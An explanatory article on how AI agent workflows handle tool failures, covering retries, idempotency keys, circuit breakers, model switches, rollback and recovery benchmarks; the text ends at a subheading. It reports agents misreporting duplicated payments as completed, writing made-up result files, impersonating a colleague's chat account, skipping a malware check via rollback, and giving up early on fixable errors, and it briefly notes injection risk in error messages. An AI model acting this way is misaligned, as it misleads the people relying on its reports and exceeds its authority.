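# Automated fallback and staged human intervention after tool failures in AI agent workflows

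## What can go wrong when an agent calls a tool

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a large language model to choose a series of actions to complete a task that a person has set. The model only produces text, so the agent relies on outside software to look up a price, edit a file or pay an invoice. It sends the software a request, known as a tool call, and reads the result before its next step. Tool calls fail for the same reasons as other networked software: servers go down, permissions expire, databases hold outdated records and replies get lost in transit. The agent can then try to recover by itself or ask a person to intervene.

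Research on that choice is new. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks. In most of its subject categories, more than half of the papers appeared in 2026.

### The agent loop

An agent works toward a goal in a loop. It takes an action, receives an observation (a web page, a database record, an error message) and uses that observation to choose its next action. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) writes this as aₜ₊₁ ∼ π(· | g, τₜ), where the agent's policy π determines the next action aₜ₊₁ from the goal g and the trace τₜ, the record of all reasoning, actions and observations so far. The harness, the software around the model, sends the tool calls, stores the trace and often retries failed calls automatically. Because every later action depends on the trace, a wrong observation at step 3 can still affect step 18.

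Small failure rates compound over a long task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that an agent that succeeds at each step with probability p completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 95% reliability per step, an agent finishes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. At 99%, it finishes about 82% of the time. The chance of success falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or about 14 steps at 95% and 69 at 99%.

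The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If the agent repaired half of its failed steps, its effective reliability would rise from 95% to 97.5% per step, and its chance of finishing 20 steps from 36% to about 60%.

The 36% estimate also assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success, which is doubtful. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum of numbers from a dictionary, a task that needs no planning, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the worse the models did at turn 100, except for models that reason at length before answering. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model" and point to a simulated vending business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs where it got stuck in loops and rarely recovered. So 36% is a rough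 baseline, and a real agent could do much better or worse.

### Four kinds of tool failure

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classifies tool failures in two ways for its benchmark, ToolMaze. A failure is explicit if the tool returns an error message and implicit if it returns a wrong result that looks normal. It is also either transient, meaning it clears on retry, or permanent. Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of failure.

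| Kind of failure | Everyday example | Response it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | A supplier's catalogue returns "Service Temporarily Unavailable" and works again a minute later | Wait, then retry |
| Explicit, permanent | The catalogue returns "Gone" because the supplier has closed it | Use another tool, or stop and report if none exists |
| Implicit, transient | A stock tool gives a count of minus four chairs because an inventory update is late | Notice the impossible value, then call again |
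| Implicit, permanent | A price tool always labels dollar prices as euros | Notice the error, discard the result, then use another tool or stop |

In practice, the agent cannot tell which row describes its failure. Error codes can suggest how long an explicit failure will last. Zhu and colleagues class codes for overload and rate limits as transient failures, and codes for missing tools and forbidden access as permanent ones. But a retry is often the only test, so the first one or two retries serve to diagnose the failure as much as to fix it. The benchmark counts only retrying, rerouting and stopping as recovery, but a person with the right authority could also fix some of the permanent failures on their list, such as a suspended account, an expired licence or an exhausted quota.

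Implicit failures are more dangerous in a long task because nothing prompts the agent to check. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early mistake persists in intermediate tables, retrieved documents and plans, which later steps reuse as if they were correct. For example, if the price tool in the table mislabels a currency at step 3 of a purchase, the quote comparison, budget check and purchase order will all be wrong but consistent with one another.

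The classification describes the reply and how long the fault lasts, but not whether the requested action took effect. This hardly matters for a tool that only reads information, since reading a price twice does no harm, but it matters a great deal for one that moves money or sends an email. A timeout looks like an ordinary transient failure, yet it can leave the agent unable to tell whether the money moved or the email was sent.

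### When recovery fails too

A tool failure occurs in a single call, and it becomes a recovery failure if the agent's own attempts to repair the failed step also fail. Most tool failures need not become recovery failures, because the agent may resolve the error without outside help, which is called self-recovery. Duan and colleagues describe an agent on an airline website that typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the mistake one step later and reopened the site three steps after that. The agent caused this error itself, but it can recover from a failed tool call in the same way.

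Recovery failures are harder to spot than tool failures because an agent can look busy throughout. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 34 of those runs, the system responded to the error, usually with a retry or a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the fault, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the trouble, so the same loop returned in another form. A change of action is therefore poor evidence of a repair. The study cannot be used to estimate how often recovery works, because it sampled only failed runs. Its annotations also came from a language model, with no check on their agreement with human judgement. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents kept making tool calls long after they had gathered enough evidence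 of a fault they could not fix.

A workflow can respond to a tool failure in two broad ways. Automated fallback needs no person. It can retry the call, substitute another tool, switch to a stronger model, undo earlier steps, deliver a reduced result or stop safely. Staged human intervention passes responsibility to a person in steps, from a single question up to a takeover, in which the person does the remaining work. Each stage begins only when the one before has failed or is unlikely to work.

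That account of staged human intervention is a working definition, because the field has no standard one and uses the same terms for different things. *LEASH* (2026) uses "escalation" for a handoff from a weak model to a strong one, with no person involved. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an escalation path that runs from an agent to a second agent and only then to a human. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), the stages are levels of autonomy that an agent earns through good work, with a person reviewing every output at the lower levels and only exceptions at the top. Duan and colleagues use "intervention" for corrective guidance from outside the agent, whether or not it comes from a human. It would be clearer to use "escalation" only for calling on a person and "model switch" for changing to a stronger model, since the two have very different costs.

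### A payment that may or may not have gone through

Suppose a manager asks a purchasing agent to buy 30 office chairs, and the order takes 20 steps. The agent checks the budget, collects quotes, reserves the stock and draws up a purchase order. At step 12 it sends a payment of €6,000. The payment service does not reply within the time limit (a timeout), so it is unclear whether the money has left the account. Eight steps remain, including booking the delivery and updating the accounts.

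When a tool call times out, the request may never have run, it may have run but the reply was lost, or it may still be in progress and take effect later. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reproduces these three cases in a sandbox of simulated services, and the agent sees the same timeout in all of them.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) works out what each response would do in situations like this. Its tasks come from software development, such as creating an issue or a release, but the same reasoning applies to payments. The reasoning depends on the idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and carry it out only once. The table applies this reasoning to the chairs and counts the resulting payments. The row for a substitute service is an inference from the paper's results for a changed key, since in both cases nothing links the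 new request to the old one.

| Agent's response | Payment never ran | Payment ran, reply lost | Payment still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Pay through a substitute service | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask the manager and wait | 0 until someone pays | 1 | 1 |

The top row is usually the obvious choice where the service honours keys. But an agent's model writes each request afresh, and Wang and colleagues point out that a retry may differ from the original, so that a key derived from the original no longer matches. The service also may not require a key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a checkout protocol with two interfaces. One requires a key for any operation that changes an order, while the other accepts a request to complete the purchase without a key. In the formal model, repeating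 a request without a key through the second interface can produce a second payment and a second order.

Checking the payment record before retrying helps only if a completed payment would already appear there. While the first request is still in progress, the record is empty, just as it would be if the request had never run. An agent that reads the empty record and pays again will pay twice if the first request also succeeds.

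Switching to a substitute service gets around an outage and is sensible for a task such as checking the weather. For buying the chairs, it carries the same risk of double payment as a retry with a new key, and the second charge may be harder to find because each service's records show one normal payment. Going back to a checkpoint, a saved state from which the task can resume, restores the agent's own records but not the money, and Wang and colleagues note that a restored agent can issue the same payment again.

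The agent's final report may not mention any of this, so the manager might learn of the second €6,000 only from a bank statement. In Li's simulations, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action. This is false success, when an agent reports that a task is done but it was not done, or not done as instructed.

Asking the manager avoids a second payment while the agent waits for an answer. But the stock reservation may lapse during the delay, and if the first payment never ran, the supplier stays unpaid. The manager's answer may also be wrong. Li's sandbox includes a simulated human operator who can see what happened to each failed request and answers after 15 simulated minutes or, in one condition, never. A real manager can't see this and may look at the same empty record as the agent, tell it to pay again, and cause the duplicate payment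 the agent was trying to avoid.

An agent's question may not reach the right person. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Reaching a person does not guarantee control either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 42 of 695 cases as intervention or handoff failures, in which someone recognised a problem but an attempt to stop the agent, override it or transfer the work did not restore human control.

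Choosing between these responses means comparing the work completed, the damage done, the delay, the computation used and the human time spent. For the purchasing agent, completed work means chairs ordered and paid for, with all 20 steps done correctly. Damage includes the duplicate payment and anything else the recovery attempt breaks. Delay runs from the timeout until the order moves again. Computation grows with every retry and every new plan. In Wang and colleagues' illustration, repeated failures turn a 20-operation task into one of 80. Human time includes the minutes the manager spends answering and working out what the agent has already done.

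A result on only one of these measures can mislead. Liu and colleagues argue that a score that counts only duplicates rewards an agent that never resolves a timeout, even when it could have retried safely. A score that counts only finished tasks gives full credit to an agent that paid again without any protection and avoided a duplicate only because the first payment had not gone through.

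## How automated fallback works

The argument for trying automation before calling a person is mainly about scale. *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, part of the guidance for agent builders from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, says, "Manual-only recovery scales poorly and can turn routine degradations into incidents." A supplier's catalogue that goes down for ten seconds may interrupt hundreds of agents at once. If a person had to restart each of them, recovery could take an afternoon. AWS offers no measurements to support the claim, and it sells the monitoring and workflow services that the guidance recommends, but the claim is hard to dispute for faults that clear by themselves.

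A cautious system starts with the simplest response, a retry, and moves to more drastic ones, ending with a safe stop. Few systems have every response in between, and many skip some of them for a given failure.

### Retry with exponential backoff

Retries make sense when the error looks transient. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* rules out retries for failed logins, invalid inputs and permission denials.

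Exponential backoff makes each wait longer than the last. With a first wait of b seconds and a maximum of C seconds, the wait before retry n is

wₙ = min(C, b × 2ⁿ⁻¹)

With b = 1 and C = 30, the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 30 seconds. Suppose the catalogue goes down for ten seconds just as the purchasing agent calls it, and each failed call returns at once. The retries come 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds after the first call, and the fourth succeeds.

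If hundreds of agents lost access to the catalogue at once, they would all retry at the same times, and the surge could bring it down again. AWS therefore recommends "full jitter", in which each agent waits a random time between zero and wₙ, to spread out the load. This halves the average wait, so the first five retries come on average at 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 7.5 and 15.5 seconds. An agent may therefore need one more retry to outlast the same outage.

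Retries can also multiply unintentionally. If the harness retries each call three times and the model repeats the failed call three times, the tool receives up to 16 requests. AWS suggests one limit for each run and another shared by all agents, since a modest limit per agent does little to protect a service that a thousand agents are calling.

The greater danger is repeating an action that has already taken effect. In one of Li's tests, the harness retried failed calls up to three times after timeouts, server errors and rate limits without telling the model, as many software libraries do. The share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

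### Idempotency: making a retry safe

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a delivery date to 14 May is idempotent, but paying a supplier €6,000 is not.

If the payment request that timed out is still in a queue, sending a second request means paying for the chairs twice, for a total of €12,000. Checking the record first doesn't prevent this, because the queued payment may not appear there yet.

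An idempotency key prevents this if the retry carries the same key as the original request. The service stores the key, such as "chair-order-417", with the payment. The first request to arrive moves the money, whether it is the original or the retry. When the other arrives, the service finds the stored key and returns the original result. Li's simulated billing service follows a convention of also rejecting a repeated key if the amount or another detail has changed.

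Careful checking cannot replace the key unless the service guarantees a maximum delay. Li proves this by comparing a payment request that was lost with one that is still on its way. The agent cannot tell them apart, so if it eventually pays again after a lost request, it will also pay again after a delayed one, and both the original payment and the retry will arrive.

In experiments, six of the strongest models available in September 2026 duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when the service had acted and only its reply was lost, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs. All 123 runs in which the agent waited at least a minute before repeating the request ended in a duplicate. In almost all of these runs, the agent had waited for the delay that the tool's description gave for new records to appear, but it counted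 the delay from the error instead of from when the request would take effect, which was unknown.

Longer waits improved results but slowed the runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited an hour before checking reached exactly-once success in 84% of runs, and runs averaged 50 simulated minutes. When keys were available for every action and the harness attached them, the success rate was 94% and runs took a minute and a half.

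When Li added an optional key to every tool, agents used it in 98% of runs without being told to, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one. It is safer for the harness to create one key for each intended action and reuse it for every retry. The service still has to check the key, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an agent's own saved record of the request cannot replace that check.

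If a tool has no keys, the harness must determine whether repeating a call is harmless. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets publishers label their tools as read-only or destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that these labels are only as trustworthy as the publisher.

### Circuit breaker

A circuit breaker stops agents from calling a tool that keeps failing. As in electrical wiring, a closed breaker lets calls through and an open one blocks them. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* calls the breaker's three states normal, blocked and probing, and gives the example thresholds below.

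| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed (normal) | It goes to the tool | Half the calls in 60 seconds fail, or five in a row time out |
| Open (blocked) | It fails at once without reaching the tool | 30 seconds pass |
| Half-open (probing) | A test call goes to the tool | Success closes the breaker and failure opens it again |

The breaker gives a failing service time to recover and keeps the agent from waiting on it. If a tool takes 30 seconds to time out, a first call and five retries take three minutes, not counting the waits between them. An open breaker returns the failure immediately, so the agent can move on to something else. AWS recommends storing the breaker's state where every agent can read it, because otherwise each agent has to detect the outage separately.

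A breaker counts errors, so it misses implicit failures such as the mislabelled currency. If it also counts invalid requests, a few agents that keep sending them can block a healthy tool for everyone. The test call is a real call, so it should read something harmless rather than send the €6,000 payment.

### What the model does with the error

If retries fail, the model usually receives the error as text and chooses the next action. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes how current software reports these errors to the model. MCP and Anthropic's API let the program that runs the tool mark the tool's result as an error. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, turns a tool exception into a message to the model by default, and developers can change the function that writes the message.

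Other frameworks offer more help as optional additions. LangChain has separate components for handling tool errors and retrying. Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and prompts the model to reflect on the failure. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can attach a script that adds context after a failed call. Woo and colleagues found no controlled test of any of these additions. They also found that common programs for running open models, such as vLLM and llama.cpp, pass the error along unchanged. So unless a developer adds something, the model often has to work out a fix from the raw error.

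Woo and colleagues tested whether the way an error reaches the model changes what the model does next. They wrote 60 scenarios with read-only tools, such as looking up a flight or a parcel, and gave each scenario three kinds of error. The right action was to repeat the call after a transient error, correct the request after an error that named a wrong value, and stop and tell the user after an error the agent could not fix.

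The researchers presented each error in four forms. They either left the error in the tool's reply or removed the failed call and restated the error in a note in the user's message, each with or without a sentence of advice. For a transient error, the advice was that repeating the call should work. The table compares the error left in the tool's reply without advice to the note with advice, for four of the eight models in this first experiment. Each figure is the share of 60 conversations in which the model took the right action.

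| Model | Transient error: repeats the call | Wrong value: corrects the call | Unfixable error: stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 100% | 2% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% → 100% | 33% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% → 100% | 98% → 100% | 2% → 0% |

Most of the models stopped too early when they saw a bare error, but Llama-3.1-8B kept calling a tool that could not work. Stronger wording did not help. Even when the note told it not to call any tool again, the model stopped in none of 60 cases, but it stopped in 59 of 60 when the message came as a new user turn after the failed call. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of correct stopping fell from 100% to 30% when it received the note without the advice.

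A second experiment used new scenarios and a wider range of models. It left the failed call in place and added the note as a new user message. Llama-3.3-70B then stopped at every unfixable error, compared with 95% of them with the error alone and 2% when the failed call was missing. Outside the Llama family, keeping the failed call made almost no difference on average.

The third experiment tested this version of the note in complete tasks, where software had to recognise the errors itself. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, the note raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. Part of the gain for the larger models comes from permanent faults, where ToolMaze counts a run as a success if the agent stops. The note made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a benchmark that scores the final state of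 longer tasks.

In a small test with a coding agent, a data service refused access because a token was missing. With the notes, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, Qwen3-8B reported it in 67% of runs and wrote a file of made-up results in 33%. Qwen3-32B did each in 50% of runs.

These results probably reflect how well models follow advice more than how well they diagnose errors, since the advice includes the right action. The models are also much weaker than the leading commercial ones. More generally, correctly identifying the fault matters a lot. The software gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A program with access to the exact type of every fault did 17 to 19 points better, even though it put its advice in the tool's reply, which had been the weaker position in the earlier experiments.

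Woo and colleagues warn against giving retry advice for tools with side effects unless something else prevents duplicates. They also point out that putting a note in the user's message is a security risk because it gives more authority to text that came from a tool, and a malicious error message could contain instructions.

### Substitute tool

A system tries a substitute when the first tool has failed permanently, its circuit breaker is open or the retries have run out. AWS recommends a fallback chain for each critical tool, from the primary tool to a secondary one, then to a reduced mode and finally to a person. It suggests storing the order in a shared tool registry so that a change reaches every agent at once. Alternatively, a model can pick a substitute when the failure happens. This handles failures nobody planned for, but the model may choose a tool that only looks equivalent.

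Small differences between tools can turn an explicit failure into an implicit one. If the first price tool includes tax and the second does not, the purchasing agent will continue after the outage but compare prices with tax to prices without it. Two tools may also depend on the same service and fail together, so the chain may have fewer independent fallbacks than it appears to. A substitute payment service brings back the risk of paying twice.

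### Model switch

There are two reasons to change models during a task. If the current model is unavailable, AWS recommends a chain of alternatives, as it does for tools. If the agent is struggling, a stronger model might do better. A stronger model can help with a misread error or a poor plan, but it will not restore an expired licence.

In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when one model continues another's work. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger Sol, and used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. They switched models at fixed points and varied what the second model received: the edited files alone, the files with a summary of the first model's record, or the files with the full record.

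The researchers based the switch points on how many steps the first model usually takes when it works alone. An early switch came at a step by which 5% to 15% of its solo runs had finished, and a late one at a step by which 25% to 50% had. Even a late switch therefore came no later than the length of a typical solo run. They did not test later switches because too few runs lasted that long. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average cost of switching from the weaker model to the stronger one. It excludes runs that finished before the switch.

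| Strategy | Claude, early | Claude, late | GPT, early | GPT, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model from the start | 80.4%, $0.64 | 78.3%, $0.77 | 83.7%, $0.42 | 83.8%, $0.50 |
| Switch with the full record | 73.1%, $1.38 | 66.4%, $1.78 | 72.3%, $0.32 | 63.9%, $0.39 |
| Switch with the first model's summary | 74.7%, $0.66 | 69.6%, $0.82 | 71.7%, $0.24 | 66.6%, $0.29 |
| Switch with the edited files only | 75.0%, $0.73 | 70.4%, $0.87 | 81.2%, $0.45 | 78.6%, $0.53 |
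| Give up and restart with the strong model | 80.4%, $0.78 | 78.3%, $0.99 | 83.7%, $0.46 | 83.8%, $0.55 |

Handing over the full record worked poorly for both pairs of models, and worse when the switch came late. On average across all switch points, it recovered 47% of the difference in success between the two Claude models and 36% of the difference between the two GPT models. For the Claude pair, it also cost more than discarding the work and restarting. The restart figures combine results from separate runs, but they include the cost of the abandoned work.

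Much of the extra cost came from the length of the record. After a switch, each step the stronger Claude model took cost 2.2 times as much with the full record as with a summary. The weaker model's mistakes may also have misled the stronger one, which would explain why removing the record raised the success rate. Telling the stronger model that a different model had done the earlier work raised the success rate by only about one percentage point.

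When the strong model started and the weaker one finished, the result reversed, and the full record helped. With it, the Claude pair solved 65.6% of problems at an average cost of $0.51, compared with 60.9% at $0.59 with the edited files alone. Whether to pass on the full record may therefore depend on how good it is.

The type of task matters too. On difficult web research questions, switching to the stronger GPT model with the full record recovered 96% of the difference in success, probably because the search results already in the record were still useful. It still cost more than a restart. These experiments differ from a real fallback because Ganz and colleagues switched at fixed points, not in response to a failure. A restart is less attractive for the purchasing agent, because starting again from step 1 does not cancel a payment made at step 12.

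### Compensating actions

If the task cannot continue, the system may need to reverse steps that already succeeded. A compensating action offsets an earlier one, for example by cancelling a booking or refunding a charge. The idea comes from database research on sagas, which are long transactions split into smaller ones, each with its own compensating action.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents. The software sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call. After a failure, it retries if the error looks transient, then uses a language model to find an alternative tool. If neither works, it undoes the logged steps, starting with the latest. In the paper's example, an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but cannot book a car, so the software cancels both bookings and tells the agent what it has done. The reverse order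 matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The purchasing agent, for instance, should cancel the purchase order before it releases the stock.

In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the software cleaned up properly in two of three runs, while an ordinary agent and an agent told to recover never did. With the more capable GPT-5.4, the software failed in all three runs. The developers were testing their own system, and three runs are too few to establish a rate.

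The software needs a list of which tool reverses which. In Perera and colleagues' system, developers can specify these pairs, and a language model looks for any they leave out. If no compensating tool is found, the software treats the original action as having no side effects. This is risky because some actions, such as emailing an order to a supplier, cannot be undone. The software could report a clean rollback while the supplier is already acting on the order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes the safer rule of classifying actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group.

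Even a successful compensation may not restore the original situation. A hotel may keep a cancellation fee, and Li counts a refunded double payment as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice. Support for undoing actions is also rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

Checkpoints reduce the work lost when a failure occurs. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP01 Design workflows in stages with incremental recovery* recommends dividing a workflow into stages and checking and saving each stage's output, so that the agent can resume from the last completed stage. But a restored agent has no record of what it did after the checkpoint, so it can repeat a payment. Wang and colleagues describe a security analysis of five agent frameworks in which a rollback also let an agent skip a malware check. A rollback therefore must not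 erase the log of the agent's actions on outside systems.

### Reduced result

A partial result is sometimes still worth delivering. If one of three supplier catalogues stays down, the purchasing agent can compare quotes from the other two. AWS treats partial delivery as the step between trying substitute tools and calling a person, and requires the system to tell users when quality has dropped. Otherwise the manager will assume the agent compared all three suppliers, and later steps will use the comparison as if it were complete.

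Returning partial results only works for tasks that can be divided. Two quotes out of three are useful, but a purchase order without a payment may be worse than no order. The made-up result files in Woo and colleagues' coding test show what can happen when an agent tries to deliver something without real results.

### Safe stop

When every remaining option could make things worse, the agent should stop and record the status of each step. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs agents, an action with an unknown outcome cannot be repeated automatically until a checking procedure finds enough evidence of what happened. In the chairs example, the agent would stop at step 12 and leave the delivery unbooked. It would report which steps it had finished, which it had not started, and that the payment's outcome was unknown.

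A safe stop limits further damage but does not finish the task. A payment still in progress can also go through after the agent has stopped. The final report should list that payment as uncertain rather than failed, because a manager who reads "failed" may well pay again.

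## How often agents recover without help

Without help, agents fix about half of the errors they make while operating desktop and browser programs, and about a third of those they make in web tasks. Both figures come from ReInBench, Duan and colleagues' dataset of 1,259 recorded runs and 1,403 errors. The errors arose naturally as the agents did ordinary benchmark tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or searching for a flight.

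### Recovery from ordinary errors

ReInBench's errors include wrong tool calls, misread instructions, unfounded assumptions and loops that make no progress. Its recovery rates therefore cover many mistakes unrelated to broken tools. An error counts as recovered once the record shows that the obstacle is gone, whether the agent undid the mistake or found another way to continue. If the run ends first, the error counts as unrecovered. Two language models labelled the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label by hand.

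| Agent's model | Type of task | Runs | Errors | Errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Computer use | 304 | 588 | 268 (45.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Computer use | 339 | 343 | 226 (65.9%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Computer use | 343 | 271 | 165 (60.9%) |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 66 (32.8%) |

The three computer-use agents together recovered from 54.8% of their errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about one error per run, compared with almost two for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and fixed a larger share of its errors. Unrepaired errors therefore fell from about 1.05 per run to 0.35. The difference in recovery rates was just as large on tasks where all three models made errors, so easier tasks do not explain it. The leading models of late 2026 are newer and may well recover more often.

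Which errors an agent can fix depends on the model as well as the task. Duan and colleagues looked at tasks where all three models made errors and at least one model fixed all of its own. Only one model fixed all its errors on 52.9% of these tasks, and all three did on 7.8%. A recovery rate measured on one model is therefore a poor predictor of another model's rate.

The web figure is weaker evidence because it comes from a single agent, SeeAct running on GPT-5. The web recordings also lacked screenshots, so the researchers had to confirm recoveries from text feedback and may have missed some.

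The median recovery took two steps in computer-use tasks and three in web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. Agents usually noticed an error about one step after making it, but the time they took to correct it varied much more.

In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the record shows no clear point where the agent noticed the error. For example, Duan and colleagues describe an agent that keeps switching between two product pages after establishing that only one product meets the requirements, and then picks the right one. An agent's failure to mention an error is therefore weak evidence that it is stuck.

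These times cover only the errors that agents eventually fixed, not the 678 they never fixed. Someone who watches an agent struggle for ten steps can't tell whether it will eventually recover or is showing over-persistence, which means continuing to act after the evidence shows that only outside help can restore progress.

Fixing errors helped mainly when the agent fixed all of them. Among 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some and 20.6% where they recovered from none. These figures may understate the benefit of partial recovery, because the partly recovered runs were probably harder. Each had at least two errors, while the other runs may have had just one. Some errors also seem to do no lasting damage, since agents completed about a fifth of the runs where they recovered from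 none, although under the simple formula for compounding failure rates any unrepaired error ends the task.

Agents may also learn from a recovery within the same run. After recovering from one error, they recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. But some types of error are easier to fix than others, and an agent that fixes an easy error once will probably fix it again, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from learning.

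### Predicting which errors an agent will fix

A system that could predict which errors an agent will fix by itself could call for help only with the others. Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, that reads the task's goal and up to five steps of the record, ending with the error.

ReCoF combines two sources of evidence. Small classifiers, trained on past errors with known outcomes, detect patterns in the text and screenshots. Each classifier j produces a score pⱼ between 0 and 1, where a higher score means recovery is less likely. Separately, a language model processes the same steps and outputs a verdict a, which is 1 if it predicts that the agent will not recover and 0 if it predicts that it will.

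A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, then combines the scores and the verdict. The weight on each classifier's score depends on the verdict:

weight on pⱼ = wⱼ + (2a − 1) × vⱼ

The weight is wⱼ + vⱼ if the language model predicts no recovery and wⱼ − vⱼ if it predicts one. The regression learns wⱼ and vⱼ from past errors. For example, if a classifier's warnings were reliable only when the language model agreed with them, vⱼ would be close to wⱼ. The classifier's score would then have a weight of about 2wⱼ when the language model agreed and near zero when it disagreed. ReCoF predicts that the agent will not recover if the final probability passes a threshold that differs by agent model.

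The table compares ReCoF with simply asking a language model for a prediction. "Caught" is the share of unrecovered errors that the method predicted, and "correct warnings" is the share of its warnings that were right.

| Agent's model | Caught: language model → ReCoF | Correct warnings: language model → ReCoF |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57% → 75% | 70% → 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% → 64% | 72% → 72% |
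| Kimi K2.5 | 44% → 59% | 50% → 71% |

ReCoF catches more of the errors that need attention, but about three in ten of its warnings are about errors the agent would have fixed anyway. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it misses more than a third of the unrecovered errors. The test used only 238 errors, all from computer-use tasks, and the results varied noticeably when the researchers retrained the part that combines the evidence.

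A working system would probably do worse, because the researchers told ReCoF the step where each error occurred. In practice, a separate program would have to find the error first, and it would sometimes get the step wrong.

The study also didn't test any interventions, so it shows that some errors are predictably hard for the agent, but not that advice or a person would have solved them. Waiting can be unsafe even when the agent is likely to recover. The purchasing agent, for example, might pay for the chairs twice before it sorts out its payment problem.

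### Recovery from failed tools

ToolMaze tests recovery from specific tool failures. Zhu and colleagues gave agents 400 tasks in areas such as travel, shopping and office work, using 270 simulated tools. Each task has one version without a fault and one for each of four kinds of failure.

The benchmark sets each fault in advance. When the agent calls the affected tool, the benchmark returns a prewritten error message or wrong result instead of the normal one. A transient fault affects only the first call, while a permanent fault affects every call to that tool. If several tools could do the same job, the fault applies to whichever the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

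The benchmark has three measures:

- **Task success rate** is the share of runs that end correctly. If a tool has failed permanently and no alternative exists, the correct ending is to stop and report the problem.
- **Recovery rate** covers only the runs that reached the fault. It is the share in which the agent responded properly, even if it failed the task later for another reason.
- **Recovery cost** measures wasted effort. For a successful run it is 1 − c\*/c, where c is the number of tool calls the agent used from the fault onwards and c\* is the smallest number that would have been enough. An agent that makes eight calls where four would do has a cost of 0.5. A failed run has a cost of 1.

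Average recovery cost can make an agent that often fails early look efficient, because runs that never reach the fault count as zero.

Zhu and colleagues ran each model with a standard prompt and with one that warned of possible tool failures. In the warning, they told the agent to check whether results were complete and reasonable, that other combinations of tools might work, and to stop if a required step was impossible. The table shows task success rates without and with the warning for three of the nine models.

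| Kind of failure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard prompt) | 77% | 71% | 70% |
| Explicit, transient | 49% → 76% | 60% → 65% | 68% → 71% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27% → 40% | 30% → 43% | 35% → 47% |
| Implicit, transient | 6% → 28% | 7% → 43% | 12% → 26% |
| Implicit, permanent | 6% → 25% | 9% → 34% | 10% → 20% |

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 28 percentage points to errors that a single retry would have cleared. With the warning, it did almost as well as when nothing failed, so it evidently could recover but often didn't try. This fits Woo and colleagues' finding that many models stop too early after a bare error message.

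Every run in these rows contains a planned fault, so the success rates say nothing about how often tools fail in practice.

#### Why implicit failures are the hardest

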